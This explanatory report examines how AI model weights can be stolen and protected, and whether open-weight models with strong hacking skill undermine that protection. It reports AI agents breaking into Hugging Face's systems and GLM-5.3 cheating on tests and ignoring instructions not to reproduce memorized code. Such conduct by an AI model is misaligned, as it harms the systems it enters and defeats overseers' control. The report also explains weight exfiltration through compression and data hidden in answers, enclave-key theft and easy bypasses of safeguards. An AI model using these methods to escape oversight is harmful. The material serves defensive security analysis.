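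*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends RAND's work on weights to research ideas, which can leak through a short conversation. It applies five similar levels and lists 44 routes of attack. Another RAND report finds that security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care depend on someone checking and enforcing compliance. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security.

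Among developers of strong flaw-finding models, Anthropic has made one of the more specific public claims about protecting weights. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3 standard, which it says involves more than 100 security controls, mainly against "sophisticated non-state attackers". One control requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

That sounds close to RAND's SL3, but Anthropic uses a separate scale and did not claim to meet RAND's. SL3 is meant to cover insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The announcement came almost a year before Mythos Preview. No independent check of Anthropic's controls against RAND's levels appears to be public. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not mean that either company meets it.

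### Limiting how much data can leave

Anthropic's standard also includes limits on outgoing data, which the company called "preliminary" in 2025. A model's answer may be a few kilobytes long, while a large model's weights run to terabytes, so the limits can leave enough bandwidth for answers but too little to steal the weights quickly.

A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

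- at 100 megabits a second: 16 trillion / 100 million = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours
- at 1 megabit a second: 16 trillion / 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The longer a theft takes, the more chances the operator has to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, express this with a simple formula. If the operator has a probability p of detecting the theft each day and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability

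(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1% chance of detection per day, a thief would complete a 185-day transfer about 16% of the time.

Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to copy. Software that runs models often stores each weight in four bits instead of 16, with little loss of quality. A thief can compress the weights further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work straight away. It can be repaired later with extra training, at far less cost than training a new model. Brown and colleagues report 16-fold compression of a model with 1.5 billion weights, though their figure of 1.15 bits per weight implies a ratio closer to 14. The repaired copy lost only 1.6% on a general knowledge test.

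They also suggest that compression ratios of 100 or more may be possible for larger models. This is much less certain, because they base it on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not report repairing and testing a large model compressed that far.

The table applies these ratios to the 2-terabyte model. The last column assumes that the thief uses ten connections at once.

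| Copy | Size | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second | Ten connections of 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | 19 days |
| Four bits per weight | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days | 5 days |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 3 hours | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 4 hours |

If the daily chance of detection is 1%, compressing the weights 16-fold would raise the thief's chance of completing the transfer at 1 megabit a second from 16% to 89%. The last column shows why the operator has to cap the total across all connections rather than each connection. The cap must also cover every server that holds a copy, or a thief could take a different piece from each.

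RAND suggests that an SL4 developer limit total output to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year, and enforce the limit in hardware. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second. At that rate, the full weights would take 20 years to send, but a copy compressed 100-fold would take ten weeks. RAND allowed for some compression in 2024 by advising developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. On that assumption, the cap falls to 10 gigabytes a year, and the compressed copy would take two years to send.

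Legitimate users share the same connection. If a token takes four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of 1 megabit a second allows 625 users at once, and a limit of 25 kilobits a second allows about 16. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits: some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too damaging to legitimate use.

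Compressing the answers would ease the conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so an operator could lower the cap without cutting off users. It also proposes that the strongest models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text. For example, a weaker model examining `save_name` could send a query about whether earlier code limits the length of the name, and a one-bit reply would be enough. A complete report with a working test input would need many more bits.

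### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server could hide parts of the weights in normal-looking answers, for example through small choices of wording. A cap on the server's output limits how fast the weights can leak this way but doesn't detect the theft.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking answers on a second server. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, the second server should pick almost the same tokens. If the first server had changed tokens to carry hidden data, its choices would differ from the second server's.

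The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes change a token. A careful thief can hide data among these differences. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check would still slow such a thief more than 200-fold, stretching a 12-day transfer to more than six years. The method works only if the thief does not also control the second server.

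Slowing a theft protects large files much better than small ones. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, sending the 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, and a two-kilobyte report on `save_name` about 530,000. A busy server could produce enough tokens to send either one in a day, so a company should not keep unpatched findings or encryption keys on the server that answers users.

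Brown and colleagues favour watermarking the weights. This takes few resources but, like watermarking a model's answers, is useful only after the theft.

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once the computer decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to keep them hidden even then, including from an intruder who controls the operating system. A typical system works like this:

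1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. It encrypts everything it writes there with a key that never leaves the chip, so the computer's owner sees only scrambled data.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program loaded into the enclave. It signs the hash with a secret key tied to that chip. The signed statement, called an attestation, proves which program is running and that it is running inside an enclave.
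3. A separate key server, which the model's developer controls, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the key for the weights in a form that only the enclave can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, runs the model and sends out the answer.

If an intruder added one line to the program to copy the weights to a file, the hash would change and the key server would not send the key. But attestation cannot show that the approved program is safe. If its developers had left a function like `save_name` in it, the hash would still match, and a long input might let an attacker take over the running program.

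RAND therefore recommends that the enclave run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers. It also recommends a stricter way of handling the key, in which the enclave generates it and never releases it. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although RAND considered the technology for graphics chips unready in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked industry and government experts to rank what matters most in AI security, and confidential computing came fourth. Several of the report's authors work for a security company that could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check them.

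### Physical attacks published in 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the enclaves of Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the machine and places a device between the processor and its memory. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also has to control the core of the operating system.

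The weakness is that the chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same once encrypted. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise when a value repeats, and the researchers used such patterns to work out secret keys.

Those keys included the ones that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can run an altered program with no protection and still produce a valid-looking proof that the approved program is running in an enclave. The developer's key server would then release the key to the weights. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this also compromises confidential computing on Nvidia's graphics chips, which run most large models.

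A few weeks before TEE.fail, researchers published two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, so it can be used against Intel's and AMD's newest protections. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories in response, but SC Media says that neither intends to issue a fix.

Commercial enclaves were not designed to resist this kind of attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory. RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing for graphics chips lacked physical protection. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, to control their own memory, encrypt the links between them, and detect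 tampering. Chip makers take years to develop such features.

Confidential computing is still useful against someone who breaks in over the internet, because they cannot insert a device into the server. It gives much less assurance against a dishonest technician in the data centre, or a state that can order the data centre's owner to cooperate. The developer also needs locked racks, guards and a rule that the key server accepts attestations only from known machines at guarded sites.

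### Computing on encrypted data

Another approach, called homomorphic encryption, never decrypts the weights on the machine that runs the model. The mail filter with two words gives a simple example. It calculated its score as 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. Some encryption schemes allow a computer to add two numbers by multiplying their encrypted forms:

Enc(a) · Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Suppose the developer gives a server the encrypted forms of 2, −1 and 0.5. If a message contains both words, the server multiplies the three encrypted numbers and gets Enc(1.5), the encrypted score, which the developer decrypts elsewhere. The server never has the weights or the score in unencrypted form, so a device attached to its memory would capture only encrypted numbers.

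A neural network is much harder to run this way. After its first layer, it has to multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers. It also needs operations such as max(0, x), which require the server to compare values without decrypting them. Encryption schemes that support these operations need far more computation for each step. A model that uses all of its trillion weights performs about a trillion multiplications for every token. If encryption made each one 10,000 times slower, an answer that normally takes one second would take almost three hours.

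Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, let a server prove that it ran a model correctly without revealing the weights. Rinberg and colleagues report that producing the proof for a model on the scale of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 1,000 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost six days. This figure doesn't apply to homomorphic encryption, because proving a calculation and hiding it are different tasks, but it shows that cryptographic methods of this kind can be far too slow for everyday use on large models.

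Homomorphic encryption could be more practical for a very small predictor, and it can also protect the customer. If the customer encrypts the function `save_name` before submitting it, the vendor can score it without reading it. Whoever decrypts the scores could still use them to copy the predictor.

### Measures for a small company

A small company that runs its own vulnerability predictor can adopt many of the measures in SL1 and SL2. It can keep the weights on one server instead of on laptops, encrypt them, store the key separately and require a hardware security key to log in. It should also record every access and delete old copies, including those in backups. RAND advises organisations at these levels to use established cloud and security products, because a system they build themselves is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

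Installing security updates quickly is just as important. RAND's SL2 allows 21 days to install them on production systems, and SL3 allows seven days for critical ones. Even seven days would have been too slow for the Rejetto flaw, which attackers reportedly exploited within one day.

Limits on outgoing data protect small models much less than large ones. A predictor with 220 million weights, the size of CodeT5, takes up 440 megabytes and could be copied out over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about an hour. Nie and colleagues' student model, with 7 billion weights, would take 31 hours. RAND acknowledges that its approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Limiting a year's outgoing data to 5% of the CodeT5-sized predictor's size would allow only about 60 kilobytes a day. That might be enough for a service that returns bare labels in batches, but not for one that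 writes reports.

Such a company could also run the predictor on a computer with no network connection, which is easier for a small model than for one that needs a data centre. Staff would have to carry code in and results out on drives that the company controls. Confidential computing may suit a company that rents its servers, since it hides both the weights and the submitted code from other people with access to the machine. A vendor that installs its predictor on customers' computers would find the weights harder to protect, because the customer controls the hardware.

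### Permitted users

None of these measures can detect whether someone will misuse the model's answers. An enclave runs the model for any request that the approved program accepts, and a cap on outgoing data must be high enough to let answers through. RAND's report excludes misuse of legitimate access from its scope, although its SL3 includes monitoring for suspicious queries. The forum members who reportedly used Mythos Preview did not need its weights to do so.

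The model's answers are also tiny compared with its weights. A two-kilobyte report on `save_name` would pass through a 1-megabit connection in less than a fiftieth of a second. At four kilobytes each, the 207,000 answers that Nie and colleagues may have collected would take under two hours, compared with 185 days for the 2-terabyte model. A bandwidth limit that makes stealing the weights impractical can therefore still let a permitted user train a copy on the answers, or collect enough reports of unpatched flaws to attack other people's software.

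## Models whose weights anyone can download

Attackers don't need to steal an open-weight model's weights, because its developer publishes them. If such a model is about as good at finding flaws as a closed one, protecting the closed model's weights no longer keeps that skill from attackers. GLM-5.3, a general language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), came close to that point in August 2026. Z.ai and several outside groups directly tested how well it finds and exploits flaws.

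### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios also reports that a programme gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* says customers could already use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API. If so, people could use the model during the delay but could not alter it or run it unobserved.

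Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the next day in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The article mentions two extra weeks of safety evaluation but gives no results. A licence is unlikely to stop a criminal who downloads the weights, and the article says this one requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service.

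Z.ai published its own measurements on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests how well models find known vulnerabilities. ExploitBench starts with a vulnerability and measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit. The table shows five of the models that Z.ai compared.

| Model | CyberGym (finding) | ExploitBench (exploiting) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
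| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 |

The first three are Chinese open-weight models, and the last two are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of both closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The company therefore intended some improvement, though the size of it may have been a surprise.

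### What outside testers found

Several tests support Z.ai's claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). When Anthropic's researchers tested the model on ExploitBench, it produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), while Claude Mythos Preview managed 56 (about 14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference is small enough to be chance. Z.ai's score of 54.4 is much higher because it includes credit for partial progress.

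The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder task, carrying out attacks with many dependent steps on simulated networks. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations. The sets of scenarios differed, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

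Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had memorized in training contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original version of `save_name`, with its length check, can find the missing check by comparison. That would not work on a company's private code, which the model has never seen, so tests on open-source projects may overstate how useful the model would be on private code. Irregular says closed models also use memorized code this way.

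### How far open models lag

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two earlier open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the gap as the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open model that performs about as well.

The institute used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and reverse-engineering programs. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

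The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI based the upper end of its four-to-seven-month estimate on this result. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even then, so DeepSeek's gap on this test was longer than seven months.

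AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skill to be on par with that of Opus 4.6.

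AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has since narrowed, but it may widen again because closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and neither open model in the comparison had matched that improvement.

Later results are mixed. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, which the best models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

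GLM-5.3 then overtook Kimi K3. Barry's short analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", which implies a gap of less than five months. Barry's estimate combines several tests, whereas the close match with Mythos Preview is in writing exploits. Anthropic also sells a competing closed model and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous.

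### What a few months are worth

If anyone will soon be able to download a similar model, protecting a closed one mainly delays attackers. AISI calls this delay "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. How much the delay helps depends on how many flaws defenders repair before it ends.

Consider a hypothetical case in which developers repair half of the remaining known flaws every three months. After t months, the share still open is

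(1/2)^(t/3)

A six-month delay leaves a quarter of the flaws open. AISI's estimated range of four to seven months leaves between 40% and 20% open. Z.ai's two-week delay would leave about 90%. Mythos Preview's head start over the GLM-5.3 weights, from 7 April to 28 August, would leave about a third.

Actual repairs have been slower. Anthropic's totals for open-source software imply that about 65% of the reported flaws with no known patch on 22 May still had none on 2 November, even if every patch recorded between those dates fixed one of them. At that pace, a six-month delay would leave about 61% of flaws unpatched instead of 25%.

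My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 of these vulnerabilities were public when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Maintainers may have patched some of the others privately, but two weeks was far too short to repair most of them, so the delay made more sense as time to test the model.

The formula also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. A new model may find vulnerabilities that older ones missed, so the list of flaws to fix can grow while developers work through it. A repair in the source code also does not protect customers until they install it. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Defenders who use the delay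 to install patches may therefore benefit more than those who only look for new flaws.

The delay is still valuable because closed models keep improving. Irregular's results suggest that someone who stole the best closed model today would get a skill that no open model yet has. Once an open model catches up, the theft gains them much less, so a developer might reasonably spend less on guarding the older weights and more on the new ones. But an open model does not reproduce everything in a closed model's weights. If the developer trained the old model on private code, someone who steals it could still try to extract that code.

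### Running a model on private code

Open weights also help defenders. A company can run the model on its own machines and search unreleased code without sending it to anyone. It can adapt the model to its programming languages and testing tools, and it pays only for computing. The developer cannot withdraw the model or change it without warning, which matters to a team that has built its checks around one version. AISI lists all these benefits and adds that some of its safety research needs access to weights.

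It also found that the open models cost less to use. A full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices. Attackers get the same savings as other users.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards on leading US models blocked the company's requests for help with the investigation. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. Defenders who depend on a closed model can lose its help during an attack because their requests look dangerous.

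Z.ai makes a broader argument about fairness. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it wants open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, which would otherwise stay with a few closed-model companies. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for maintainers. This would help volunteers who cannot run the model themselves, although many already have more reports than they can handle.

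Running a large model privately is hard for a small team. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to its download page, and would need about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. Even at four bits per weight, it would need about 375 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation has. A small company would probably have to rent servers, so its code would still leave the company, but would go to a computing provider rather than a model developer. Confidential computing could limit what that provider sees. A smaller model would avoid the need to rent servers but might find fewer flaws.

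A company should also restrict what a downloaded model can do. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. An agent might likewise fail to follow instructions about which files or machines to leave alone, so it should run in an isolated environment with access only to the code it has to check.

### Safeguards after release

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor its work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. As with stolen weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring, and AISI says learned refusals are often easy to reverse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques frequently got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against protected Claude models. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or changed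 the model after release.

The release is also permanent, because no one could recall all the copies. The download page recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month, though automated systems and repeat visitors probably account for many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten their rules after a mistake, but Z.ai would have to remove the dangerous skill before publishing the weights, thoroughly enough that others could not easily restore it.

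### Whether repair can be separated from attack

Ideally, a developer would publish a model that can find and repair flaws but not exploit them. However, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a 2026 paper by Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues, argues that defenders should build offensive agents. Attackers can use open-weight models or train their own, so filtering other models' training data and training those models to refuse will not stop them. Defenders therefore need to find what an attacker's agent would find, which requires similar skills.

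One technical argument for treating defensive and offensive skills as inseparable is that defenders confirm a flaw by taking some of the early steps of an attack. An agent that suspects an overflow in `save_name` has to find an input that reaches the function and show that it crashes the program. ExploitBench counts reproducing a crash among the early stages of exploitation. The later stages are reading and writing memory at will, redirecting the program, and running the attacker's own code. Whoever writes the patch also has to understand how an attacker could use the flaw, or the patch may block only the test input and leave the overflow open.

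But a defender doesn't need all of those stages to make a repair. A crash is enough to justify adding a length check to `save_name`, whether or not anyone can use the overflow to take control of the machine. The later stages mainly help a defender decide which flaws to repair first. A developer could try to keep a model's ability to produce crashes and remove its ability to carry out the later stages. Zhuo and colleagues suggest keeping offensive agents in supervised test networks and passing what they learn on to agents meant only for defence, which assumes that offensive and defensive abilities can be at least partly separated.

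Z.ai's figures are mixed on whether the skill of finding flaws can be separated from the skill of exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored only 4.5 points below GLM-5.3 at finding flaws but 22 points below it at exploiting them, so a model can be good at one and much weaker at the other. Yet when Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further, its finding score rose by 7 points and its exploiting score by 30. Training meant to improve finding seems to have improved exploitation at least as much, though we can't tell from these figures which skill grew more, because the scales differ and finding scores were already high. Z.ai also hasn't said how much of the training involved writing exploits. To settle the question, Z.ai would have to train one copy of the base model to find and repair flaws, train another to exploit them as well, and test both copies on both skills.

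### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can leave exploit code and attack tutorials out of the training data. The best evidence that the effect survives retraining comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from their models' training data. The models did poorly on questions about the subject but kept their general abilities. They also withstood far more retraining than models whose safeguards were added after training, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

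Exploitation may be harder to filter out because it depends less on particular facts and can come from general coding ability, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview. Filtering the initial training text also doesn't stop a model from learning through practice later. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, for example, came entirely from post-training. Others with the published weights and enough computing power could give a filtered model similar practice.

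Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, tested a method called RMU on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, including cyberattacks. One model's score on the cyber questions fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point. But the model also got worse at answering questions about ordinary computer security, a defensive skill that a developer would want to keep. The questions tested knowledge, so the experiment does not show how well the altered model could find, repair or exploit a flaw in a real program.

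The removal was also easy to reverse. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that a small amount of further training, even on unrelated text, restored most of what RMU had suppressed. The method had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it. Hiding it may be acceptable for a closed model, whose users cannot freely retrain it, but is little use for a model that anyone can download.

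Anthropic reportedly tried to reduce the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, during training while preserving its other abilities. Claude Security's customers still used the model to patch many vulnerabilities, so it remained useful for repair. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparison with a version trained without that step. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much exploitation skill the model lost or how many more flaws it might otherwise have found.

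A vulnerability predictor separates finding flaws from exploiting them more completely, because it returns a label and cannot write an exploit even if someone steals its weights. Z.ai arguably released an attack tool when it published GLM-5.3, but a company could publish a predictor without doing so. An attacker could still use the predictor's warnings to choose which functions to give GLM-5.3.
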